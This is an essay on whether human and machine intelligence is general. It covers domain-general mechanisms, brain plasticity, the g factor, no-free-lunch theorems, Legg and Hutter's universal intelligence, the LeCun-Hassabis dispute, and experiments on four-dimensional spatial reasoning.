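### Problems that no ancestor had met

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that people have modules and could not have evolved with general mechanisms alone. But they think general mechanisms also evolved to deal with problems that do not recur. A module relies on a stable link between a cue and a good response, and a new problem has no such link.

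They separate goals from methods to answer the objection about measuring success. Evolution gave children hunger, and a child knows it has succeeded when the hunger stops. It can cry for a parent, copy a sibling or work out how to open the cupboard, and any mechanism that helps is useful. Hunger also narrows the huge range of things the child might do. This seems a good answer, though it does not cover dangers that nobody could notice in one lifetime. Avoiding inbreeding, for instance, probably needs a specific aversion.

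Chiappe and MacDonald cite the changing climate as evidence that human ancestors often faced new problems. Over the past million years, Europe repeatedly switched between dense forest and cold steppe, sometimes within decades. The human line's largest increases in brain size coincided with the largest climate swings. This evidence is only suggestive, because many other mammals lived through the same changes without becoming nearly as flexible as people.

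Their evidence from animals is more direct. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, a setup ravens would rarely encounter in the wild. With little trial and error, some worked out how to pull up a length of string with the beak, hold it down with a foot and repeat. They ignored strings tied to rocks. In people, general test scores predict performance best when a task is new, and they stop predicting it after enough practice if the task stays the same.

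The two sides are closer than they appear. A particular drought or unfamiliar fruit might never come up again, but every generation has to cope with unfamiliar things. Natural selection could therefore favour a mechanism for handling novelty through the same process that Cosmides and Tooby describe. Their warning about jacks of all trades is convincing if a general mechanism has to replace the specialised ones, but such a mechanism could instead work alongside them and take over when none of them applies.

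### How fixed are the brain's parts?

Neuroscientists have found several cases in which a part of the brain takes on a different job. This should be hard if evolution built each part for a single job.

Researchers rewired the brains of newborn ferrets by destroying some of the pathways that normally carry sound and sight, so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the brain that relays sound. Visual signals then reached the auditory cortex, where many cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether the animals could use these signals. They rewired only one side of the brain and taught the ferrets to go to one waterspout for a light and another for a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light, which suggests that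 they used their auditory cortex to see.

The experiment shows that the signals a patch of cortex receives early in life strongly influence what it does, but not that cortex can take on any function. The rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, and their cells formed a less orderly map. Sight and hearing may also require similar processing, so the auditory cortex may not have had to change much.

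Blind people provide evidence that does not depend on surgery. Many who lost their sight early use their visual cortex to read Braille. In 1997, Cohen and colleagues disrupted this area with magnetic pulses while volunteers read by touch. Blind readers made more errors, but sighted people feeling raised letters did not. One woman, blind from birth, could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain, though she could still feel the dots. Other studies have found that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to spoken sentences.

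The pulses and the strokes matter because brain scans alone could have picked up activity that made no difference to reading. But the job may not be completely new to the visual areas. The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that such changes mostly strengthen existing connections. Sighted people's visual areas also receive some signals about touch and language, which sight normally masks.

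Reading is a useful case because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a brain area specialized for reading to have evolved. Yet nearly all literate people have a small area on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words. Damage to it can leave someone able to write but unable to read what they have just written. Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, some of whom had never learned to read. In better readers, the area responded more to words and slightly less to faces, which suggests that reading had taken over tissue previously used for something else.

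A culturally invented skill such as reading can acquire its own patch of cortex, so finding a specialised area in adults does not show that it was there at birth. But the reading area is in nearly the same place whether people read English or Chinese. If cortex were completely interchangeable, this area could be almost anywhere. Its location probably suits reading because of existing connections to vision and language. Writing systems may also have been easier to learn when their symbols used shapes that the visual system already handled well, in which case scripts partly adapted to the brain.

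This evidence mainly counts against the idea that the brain is made up of fixed parts with one job each. It doesn't settle how many faculties people have, because one general learning process could set up many specialised areas, and evolution could have set up some of them in advance.

### Why test scores go together

Differences between people are a separate source of evidence. If abilities were entirely unrelated, someone with a large vocabulary would be no more likely than anyone else to be good at mental rotation. In fact, almost all mental tests correlate positively. A correlation of 0 means that one score does not help to predict the other in a straight-line way, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. Spearman published these figures for English schoolboys in 1904:

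| | Classics | French | English | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| **French** | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **English** | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 |
| **Maths** | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 |

To extract *g*, a statistician looks for one hidden score per pupil that would account for all of these correlations. A subject's *loading* is its correlation with that hidden score. If *g* is the only thing two subjects have in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of about 0.95 for classics, 0.86 for French, 0.81 for English and 0.77 for maths predict all six correlations to within about 0.03. French and maths, for example, should correlate at 0.86 × 0.77, or 0.66, and the actual figure is 0.67.

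Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for, about 90% for classics and 59% for maths. Larger sets of more varied tests give lower figures. They also contain clusters, such as verbal tests and spatial tests, whose members correlate more strongly with one another than g alone would predict.

Several quite different processes would produce the same table, so the good fit doesn't establish that each boy had some amount of a single mental resource. Spearman thought of this resource as a kind of mental energy.

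### What could produce g?

The most obvious possibility is a *single common cause*, something that differs between people and affects every task, such as how fast or reliably their nerve cells work. Working memory is a popular candidate. Chiappe and MacDonald cite a study by Kyllonen and Christal that found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between working memory and reasoning. However, working memory involves several processes, including storing information and ignoring distractions, and nobody has found one simple property of the brain that accounts for most of g.

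Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without a common cause. In his *sampling theory*, the mind has a huge number of small, independent elements, and each test uses many of them. Two tests correlate because they share some elements. Suppose one test uses a random 64% of the elements and another uses a random 49%, with all elements equally important. The expected correlation is the square root of 0.64 × 0.49, which is 0.56. g would produce the same correlation if the tests had loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, but in Thomson's theory no single element matters much. The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe the elements or count how many a test uses.

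Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed *mutualism*, in which abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words, and knowing more words makes stories easier to remember. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at the level it would have reached alone, plus a fraction *m* of the other's level. If the starting potentials are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the finished abilities is 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.55 when *m* is 0.3. Kievit and colleagues (2017) found some support for mutualism. Among people aged 14 to 24, those with better reasoning gained more vocabulary over the following year or so, and those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning. Mutualism also implies that abilities are less closely related early in childhood, but the evidence on that is mixed.

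Kovacs and Conway (2016) combined some of these ideas in *process overlap theory*. Every test uses processes specific to its domain, such as handling words or shapes, along with general ones that control attention and keep track of goals. The general processes come up in far more tests, which is why scores correlate. They also act as bottlenecks, so someone who keeps losing track of the goal will fail a spatial puzzle no matter how good they are with shapes. This would explain why g is most closely related to unfamiliar reasoning problems, which make heavy demands on attention, and why tests tend to correlate more strongly among people with lower scores.

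| Explanation | Why scores go together | What g is |
|---|---|---|
| Single common cause | One property of the mind or brain affects every test | A measure of that property |
| Sampling | Tests share many small elements | A summary of the overlap |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another to grow | A result of development |
| Process overlap | Many tests need the same few control processes | A summary that mostly reflects those processes |

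These explanations can all be partly true, and it is hard to separate them using test scores collected on a single occasion. Process overlap theory seems the most promising because it fits the evidence for both specialised and general mechanisms. It also matches Chiappe and MacDonald's proposal, since solving a new problem requires controlling attention and tracking goals. Only the common cause explanation treats g as one faculty, and the correlations do not favour it over the others.

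### When abilities come apart

Some people have abilities so uneven that a single faculty could not explain them all. *Savants* have one outstanding skill alongside serious difficulties elsewhere. Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli studied Christopher, a man who could read or speak more than 15 languages but scored far below average on non-verbal tests and could not live independently. He learned Berber easily but had more trouble with an invented language that broke the usual patterns of human grammar. Ordinary students learned some of its odd rules better than he did, perhaps by treating them as puzzles. His talent for languages was evidently not a general talent for finding rules. However, savants often practise their skill obsessively, so it is hard to tell how much of the unevenness was there from the start.

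People with *dyscalculia* have lasting trouble with numbers that their general ability does not explain. Landerl, Bevan and Butterworth (2004) found that eight- and nine-year-olds with dyscalculia were slow even at counting dots and saying which of two digits was larger, but performed normally on memory tests. This suggests that arithmetic depends partly on something specific to number. But researchers often choose participants whose other scores are normal, which makes the problem look more isolated than it usually is. Many people with dyscalculia also have difficulties with reading or attention.

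Williams syndrome is a genetic condition in which about 26 genes are missing from one copy of chromosome 7. Adults with it usually have low IQ scores and great difficulty copying a pattern of blocks, but they often speak fluently and have large vocabularies. Some researchers took this as proof that language is a separate module, unaffected by the missing genes. Paterson and colleagues (1999) compared people with Williams syndrome and people with Down syndrome, and found different patterns in adults and toddlers. Adults with Williams syndrome had larger vocabularies than adults with Down syndrome but did worse with numbers. Toddlers in the two groups had vocabularies of about the same size, and those with Williams syndrome were better at noticing changes in number. The adult pattern had developed over time, so it cannot simply show which modules were intact at birth.

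Such cases are compatible with g, which describes an average tendency and so allows exceptions. They rule out a single mechanism behind every ability, but they can't show that people have no general mechanism, because someone might have ordinary general ability and a fault in one of the specialised systems it relies on.

### Why g cannot show what everyone shares

Even a perfect explanation of g would not settle whether human flexibility is one faculty or many. A general ability that everyone had to the same degree would not produce a g factor. A g factor can also appear without any general ability. If phones were built from a dozen single-purpose chips and their batteries varied in quality, a weak battery would slow down every chip in its phone. Tests of the chips across many phones would then show a strong general factor, even though none of the phones had a general ability.

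A g factor also appears in animals. Chiappe and MacDonald describe an experiment by Crinella and Yu in which a single factor accounted for 34% of the variation in rats' scores on five problem-solving tasks, a figure they consider comparable to those from human studies. Since rats cannot learn algebra, a g factor evidently does not require anything like the breadth of human abilities.

Better evidence about what people share comes from interfering with a mechanism and seeing which abilities suffer. In the 1990s John Duncan and colleagues compared people with frontal lobe damage to healthy people who did equally well on tests of acquired knowledge. The patients scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of unfamiliar reasoning problems. Some could repeat an instruction correctly and still fail to act on it. The patients had kept much of what they had learned but lost part of what people use to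 deal with something new.

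## Could any mind be perfectly general?

Some limits on learning apply to every possible mind. A perfectly general mind would do at least as well as any other mind at every possible task, and short proofs show that no such mind can exist. People draw very different conclusions from these proofs. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks general intelligence is an illusion, while Demis Hassabis thinks human brains are extremely general.

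### Three mushrooms

An imaginary island has three kinds of mushroom, red, white and brown. Each kind is either safe or poisonous, so there are eight possible islands (2 × 2 × 2). A forager who knows whether the red and white kinds are safe has to predict whether the brown kind is. The table gives the results for a forager who assumes brown is like white, and for another who assumes it is the opposite.

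| Red | White | Brown | "Brown is like white" | "Brown is the opposite of white" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Safe | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
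| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |

Each forager is right on four of the eight islands, and no other rule would do better. Whatever a forager knows about red and white, two islands remain possible, one where brown is safe and one where it is poisonous. If all eight islands are equally likely, any rule has the same chance of being right as a coin toss.

This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It implies that all methods of searching for the best option do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

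The theorem assumes that every possibility is equally likely, and someone who believed this could never learn from experience. Over a hundred mornings, there are 2^100 possible sequences of the sun rising or not rising. If all were equally likely, then after 99 sunrises the chance of another would still be one in two. But the real world has patterns. Mushrooms that look alike are often related, and related species often contain the same poison. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Chollet making the same point, that the universe is itself a specialised environment because it has particular physical laws.

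A mind could therefore do well at almost everything that actually happens. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the no-free-lunch theorems "uninteresting" because nobody needs a mind that succeeds in all environments. But the theorems still matter because they imply that every learner must start with some assumption about the world. A forager who assumes that similar mushrooms have similar effects will do badly on an island where they don't.

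The theorem also applies to an AI that stores many algorithms and chooses between them, because the AI needs a rule for choosing. Yampolskiy suggests that such an AI could escape the theorem, but a forager who knows both rules in the table still has to pick one using only what they learned from red and white, and will still be right on four islands out of eight.

### Scoring a mind in every world

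Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence replaces equal odds with a preference for simple worlds. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program |
| μ | An environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards |
| E | The set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1 |
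| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |
| Σ | An instruction to add up the results |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 30-bit program has a weight of about one billionth. Earning 1% of the possible reward in the simpler environment therefore adds about 10,000 times as much to an agent's score as earning all of it in the more complex one. Deep Blue scores badly partly because chess, its only game, takes a fairly long program to describe.

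There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, or the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best guess. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5. Both answers fit the four numbers, but people prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

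No computer can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating an agent's score by testing it in a random sample of environments.

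The scores also depend on the programming language. An environment that a short program can describe in one language may need a longer program in another, so changing the language could reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because it needs exact values of K, the length of the shortest program that describes each environment, and no algorithm can compute K in general.

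Even AIXI could not do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. The player gets the note only by saying yes. After twelve rounds, any sensible player has noticed this and says yes. But in another version of the game, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player who had missed the pattern might say no and survive. The two versions are identical until that point, so no player can be sure of doing best in both, however intelligent they are and however much computing power they have.

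Nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that some learning algorithms might do about as well as people, since much of the human brain is set up to process information from the senses. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* predicts that people would score very low. That prediction is far from certain, because most of the weight goes to very simple environments, where people should be able to spot the pattern.

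### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, shortly before leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they lack the memory to explore enough moves. In February 2026 he gave route planning and equation solving as further examples, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

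Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" to treat general intelligence as universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models could learn anything computable, given enough resources, because they are approximately Turing machines, a kind of idealised computer. He also drew a different lesson from chess. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, he said, but people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

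LeCun then set out his case more fully in a 2026 paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They say that a definition of AGI should be consistent, describe something achievable, and let researchers measure progress. They reject definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, because they don't consider those abilities general. They reject Legg and Hutter's measure because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. But a measure can be useful even if no system can reach the top of its scale.

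Instead of AGI, they propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, with separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry.

### Counting functions

LeCun argues for human specialisation by counting the possible visual tasks that use signals from the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. He treats each fibre in the nerve as either on or off. A visual task, such as spotting a cat, assigns a yes or a no to each pattern of signals. With three fibres there would be 2³, or 8, patterns. Each pattern could get either answer, so there would be 2⁸, or 256, possible tasks. With ten fibres there would be 1,024 patterns and 2^1,024 tasks, far more than the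 number of atoms in the observable universe. The real nerve has about a million fibres, so there would be 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks.

LeCun then estimates how many of these tasks a brain could do. If it has 100 trillion connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits. It can therefore be in at most 2^(3.2×10^15) different states, and each state can correspond to at most one task. That exponent has 16 digits, while 2^1,000,000, the exponent for the number of possible tasks, has 301,030 digits. A brain could therefore do only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. LeCun had used an earlier form of the argument in the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 interview, and concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized".

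The sums are right, but they don't show that people in particular are specialised. With only 52 fibres there would be more tasks than brain states. Even a computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would have too few states once there were 266 fibres. An ant, a person and this computer would all fail at practically every task in LeCun's count, so we can't use the count to tell which of them is more general.

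Almost all of the tasks are also arbitrary. A typical one is a list of 2^1,000,000 unrelated answers that no shorter rule could generate, so nobody could describe it. If we include only tasks that someone could describe in a million characters of text, at eight bits per character, there are at most 2^8,000,000 of them, far fewer than the number of possible brain states. A brain might still be unable to learn many of these tasks, but we can't infer that from LeCun's count.

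LeCun made a better argument in the same AI Podcast interview. He imagined cutting someone's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random order. He claimed the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if this happened in infancy. The visual cortex mostly connects neurons that are close together, which suits a world in which neighbouring points usually belong to the same object. After the operation, signals from neighbouring points would arrive far apart in the cortex. The signals would contain as much information as before, so a learner that made no assumptions about which inputs belonged together would do as well as it would have without the operation.

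This thought experiment suggests that human vision is specialised, because a different kind of learner could succeed where people would fail. Nobody could ethically test it on a child. The rewired ferrets that learned to see with their auditory cortex don't settle the question, because the fibres from their eyes kept some of their original order. But engineers who recorded the scrambled signals could probably work out the right order, since neighbouring points in a scene tend to change together. So a person might be unable to learn to see through the scrambled nerve but still be able to help design a device that fixed it.

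Machines can detect patterns that people miss. Yampolskiy cites programs that can predict from a photograph of the back of the eye whether someone smokes, and others that can recover a password from the sound of typing. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1998 that computers were good at arithmetic and catching up at chess, but still far behind people at walking and social interaction. He thought people are strong in areas that were long important for survival and weak in those far removed from it.

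This evidence supports a moderate version of LeCun's view, in which human abilities are uneven and evolution explains much of the unevenness. Goldfeder and colleagues go further, saying that people are completely incapable of tasks outside the narrow range that matters to their existence, and adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. But people learn algebra, piano playing and aircraft design, which were not among those tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that these skills reuse evolved abilities, as reading reuses vision, but that would mean evolved abilities can cover a very wide range of tasks.

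### A person as a computer

Hassabis's argument relies on the *Turing machine*, which Turing introduced in 1936. It is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines can run any program written on their tape. Turing based the idea on a clerk working with pencil and paper, and a person could carry out every step by hand. A person with unlimited paper and time who made no mistakes could therefore run any program.

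Real people could not finish long programs. A computer that performs a billion steps a second can finish a program with 10^12 steps in about 17 minutes. At one step a second, a person would need about 31,700 years without sleep, and would make a million mistakes even at a rate of one per million steps. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis on similar grounds, and they also doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines.

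Another problem is that so many things meet Hassabis's standard. With enough extra memory, a laptop from the 1990s could run any program too, but it cannot learn chess or anything else until someone installs the right program. If being approximately a Turing machine made something extremely general, the laptop would be extremely general. The standard separates people from other animals, since no other animal can follow an arbitrary set of written instructions, but it cannot show how people compare with other minds that can follow them.

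Running a program is also different from understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese using a rulebook to write convincing replies in Chinese. A clerk could run AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, in the same way. A single move would take many lifetimes of arithmetic, but the clerk would eventually play better chess than Carlsen. The clerk would not need to know that the symbols had anything to do with chess, and would be unable to explain why a bishop had moved or adapt to a slight change in the rules.

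Even if the clerk and the paper together play chess, the skill was in the program before the clerk arrived. General intelligence is a capacity to learn, and the clerk has learned nothing about chess. Besides following instructions, people can study a program, find shortcuts and sometimes work out why it succeeds, but Turing's result does not guarantee that they can always do this. It therefore does not establish the physicist David Deutsch's claim that people can explain anything that has an explanation.

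Hassabis says that brains could *learn* anything computable, which is a stronger claim than that they could run any program. Taken literally, the claim is false even with unlimited time, memory and data. For any program that predicts what will happen next, one could design a world that runs a copy of the program and makes the opposite of each prediction happen. If the program predicts that the sun will rise, the sun does not rise. The program will always be wrong, but a second program could always be right by running the first and reversing its answers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963. It also applies to brains if a computer could simulate one.

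Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn, and concludes that humans are not general. Putnam's argument implies that no program could meet this definition either. The argument relies on a world designed to make a particular learner fail, which is not a concern in practice. A world that made a person fail every time would probably have to contain a working simulation of that person's brain, and Legg and Hutter's formula would give such a complicated world almost no weight.

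### The hash and the helicopter

People would probably be hopeless at predicting what a random Turing machine will do, but a commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* replied that nothing with limited computing power could do it. That seems right for programs that run for a very long time, because often the only way to find out what they do is to run them. Programs that finish sooner are a fairer test, since a laptop can run a million steps almost instantly. People do badly at these when working in their heads, mostly because of slow speed and poor memory, which are resource limits.

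Yudkowsky describes a problem that even a vastly superior mind could not solve. A *hash function* turns any text into a string of digits. The calculation is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function. Suppose someone picks a long random string, calculates its hash, and writes a tiny program that only prints the original string. The program instantly produces a string with that hash. If the hash function is secure, no other mind could do so without looking inside the program or tricking someone into revealing the string. Even if the string were only 256 bits long, a computer that made a billion billion guesses a second would need more than 10^51 years to try every possibility.

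Yudkowsky argues that no intelligence is perfectly general, because small programs can solve some problems that far more intelligent minds cannot. He warns against concluding that generality doesn't exist, or that there is nothing remarkable about how much more people can learn than chimpanzees. Similarly, no vehicle can go everywhere, but a helicopter can reach far more places than a train, even though a train can go through tunnels that a helicopter cannot.

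Goldfeder and colleagues come close to this mistake when they conclude that human intelligence is not general because people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Every finite mind has this limit, but some can handle far more problems than others.

### General over what?

Chollet avoids much of this trouble by saying that a mind is general only relative to a *scope*, or range of tasks. For him, human intelligence is general over the tasks within human experience. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet distinguishes this from *universality*, which would extend to any task a mind could practically tackle within our universe. Even universality would include far fewer tasks than the no-free-lunch theorem covers, and most of the theorem's tasks could never arise.

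Goldfeder and colleagues call it a contradiction to say that something is general in a limited sense. But people often use the word this way. A general practitioner treats a wide range of illnesses but refers some patients to specialists, and a general store does not sell everything. Chollet's usage seems reasonable as long as speakers make the scope clear.

Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is therefore verbal. Both accept that finite minds must specialise to some extent, that chess programs beat Carlsen, and that people can learn an impressive range of things. Hassabis thinks "general" is the right word for such a mind, and LeCun disagrees. The choice of word has some practical importance. Sullivan (2025) notes in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* that AI companies have used their quest for AGI to win investment and charm policymakers. Goldfeder and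 colleagues also worry that a misleading label will encourage researchers to copy human abilities when machines could do better.

The factual disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words:

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| How many useful tasks are beyond people, with and without tools? | Finding tasks that other learners can master and people cannot, even after long practice |
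| Does a broad mind have to be weaker at each task? | Comparing broad and specialised systems that use equal resources |
| How quickly can people learn tasks unlike anything their ancestors did? | Timing people and machines on new tasks, with the same tools and experience |

Whether human intelligence is general or bounded would also affect how researchers build AI. Chollet observes that if universal intelligence exists and human brains implement it, copying the brain could be the quickest way to reach the field's final goal. If human intelligence is instead a broad but makeshift ability that suits human tasks, AI research has no such final goal.

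Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy has less energy for each task as the number of tasks grows, and would have practically none for each if there were infinitely many. This is convincing if the tasks have nothing in common. But learning one task often helps with another, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training a system on several related tasks can improve its performance. They also point out that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another. How much a system loses by taking on more tasks therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common.

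*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* uses invented numbers to show how a specialized mind could be more powerful than a general one that is equally hard to build. Suppose a mind has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. Suppose also that minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided mind is the most powerful. Whether real minds are like this is an open question. A commenter objected that people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced a specialist in either, which suggests that training a generalist may be one of the best ways to get a specialist.

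AlphaZero used one learning procedure to produce a separate specialist for each game, which partly supports both sides. Goldfeder and colleagues could welcome this result, since they want systems that can quickly learn to specialise. But Hassabis and many others would call a learning procedure general if it could do this across enough domains.

The remaining question is how far human learning extends. Chess is a poor test of this because people are limited mainly by how many moves they can examine. A better test would be a task with simple rules that people had no evolutionary reason to be good at, such as navigating a four-dimensional space.

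## Can people learn to reason in four spatial dimensions?

Three numbers give an object's position in ordinary space: how far it is left or right, forward or back, and up or down. A four-dimensional space would have one more direction to move in, at right angles to the other three. (The fourth dimension here is not time.) The rules of ordinary geometry would still apply, with one more number, but our ancestors never moved in such a space. If people can learn to navigate it, their spatial abilities extend well beyond the world in which those abilities evolved.

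### A bug that escapes from a square

Nobody can point in the fourth direction, but Aflalo and Graziano (2008), in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, illustrate it with a bug that lives on a flat plane and can't leave it. A square of four lines around the bug imprisons it. If something lifts the bug slightly above the plane, it can pass over the lines, and to the bug the walls seem to have vanished. To hold it again, someone would have to stack more squares on the first until the lines became walls with some height.

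A person in a locked room would be in the same position if there were a fourth dimension. Aflalo and Graziano call its two directions "hot" and "cold", though these are only labels. Someone who moved slightly in the hot direction could walk out past the walls, because the walls exist only at their own "temperature". To keep the person in, each wall would also have to extend in the hot–cold direction, making it a solid block instead of a flat surface. The cell would also need a block on its hot side and another on its cold side. This cell is a *hypercube*, which has eight cubic sides, 16 corners and 32 edges. An ordinary cube has six square sides, eight corners and 12 edges.

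### Six ways to turn

Rotation gets complicated faster than the number of dimensions grows. Turning happens in a plane, as when a clock's hand sweeps round its face, and each pair of directions gives one such plane. A space with *n* dimensions therefore has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 basic planes of rotation:

| Dimensions | Planes of rotation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 |

In three dimensions, a person can shake their head, nod it, or tilt it towards a shoulder. A fourth dimension, whose two directions are called hot and cold here, adds three more turns. Each turns the hot-cold axis towards one of the familiar axes, which are forward-back, left-right and up-down. In the left-right case, a person keeps facing the same wall while a corridor on their hot side swings round to their right.

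This mixing distinguishes the fourth dimension from an ordinary property like weight. A heavy box is heavy from every angle, but a corridor that runs in the hot direction can end up running to the left. The mixing also makes it possible to turn a solid object into its mirror image. To do this to a paper L on a table, someone has to pick it up and flip it over, because sliding it around isn't enough. In the same way, a left-hand glove flipped over through the fourth dimension would come back as a right-hand glove.

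### Seeing, navigating and calculating

Reasoning in four dimensions could mean several things. *Seeing* a hypercube would mean experiencing it as a solid whole, as people do with a cube. *Navigating* means keeping track of where things are while moving and turning. *Calculating* means getting the right answer with numbers or symbols, with or without a mental picture.

A person may have one of these abilities without the others. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020), a review of research on the subject, mentions experiments in which people wore glasses that turned everything upside down. With practice, some could ride a bicycle through city streets, but the world generally still looked upside down to them.

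The brain works out a third dimension from the flat image that the eye receives, so perhaps it could work out a fourth. But the laws of optics determine how a three-dimensional scene becomes a flat image. Ogmen and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many ways to flatten a four-dimensional scene, and nothing in nature favours any of them. The psychologist Frances Wang divided the problem in two in a talk that Flicker (2004) wrote up in *Notes from Frances Wang's lecture on Multi-Dimensional Comprehension*. People clearly have a general ability to assemble partial views into a whole, but she doubted whether they could imagine the space that a four-dimensional whole would occupy.

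### A maze with a fourth direction

Aflalo and Graziano tested navigation with a computer game that five adults played at home, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. Each four-dimensional maze was a single corridor with four straight stretches and three right-angle bends. One bend went left or right, one up or down, and one hot or cold, in random order. The screen showed the corridor in perspective, with a red tint for things on the player's hot side and a blue tint for things on the cold side.

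At the end of the corridor, players had to turn until the crosshairs pointed straight back at the start, which was out of sight. To do this, they had to keep a running total of the distances and turns, as a desert ant does to head straight home after wandering in search of food. Their score was the angle between the direction they chose and the correct one. Random pointing would give an average error of 90°. The program gave players their error after each maze so they could learn from it.

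Memorising the mazes would not have worked. The game drew from a library of 100, out of 12,288 possible layouts, and the fastest player learned the task in about 30 tries. Players also could not simply keep a separate count of hot and cold, as someone in a lift can count floors. A lift passenger faces the same way all the way up, but these players could only move forwards or backwards, so they had to turn to face each new stretch, and every turn mixed the directions again.

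### What it costs to ignore one corridor

A player with no grasp of the fourth dimension could still do much better than chance by ignoring one stretch of corridor. If all four stretches are one unit long, the way back to the start goes one unit along each of four perpendicular directions, written (1, 1, 1, 1). A player who ignores the first stretch will point along (0, 1, 1, 1) instead.

By Pythagoras's theorem, these two arrows have lengths √4 = 2 and √3. Multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives 3. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 3/(2 × √3), or about 0.87, so the angle is 30°.

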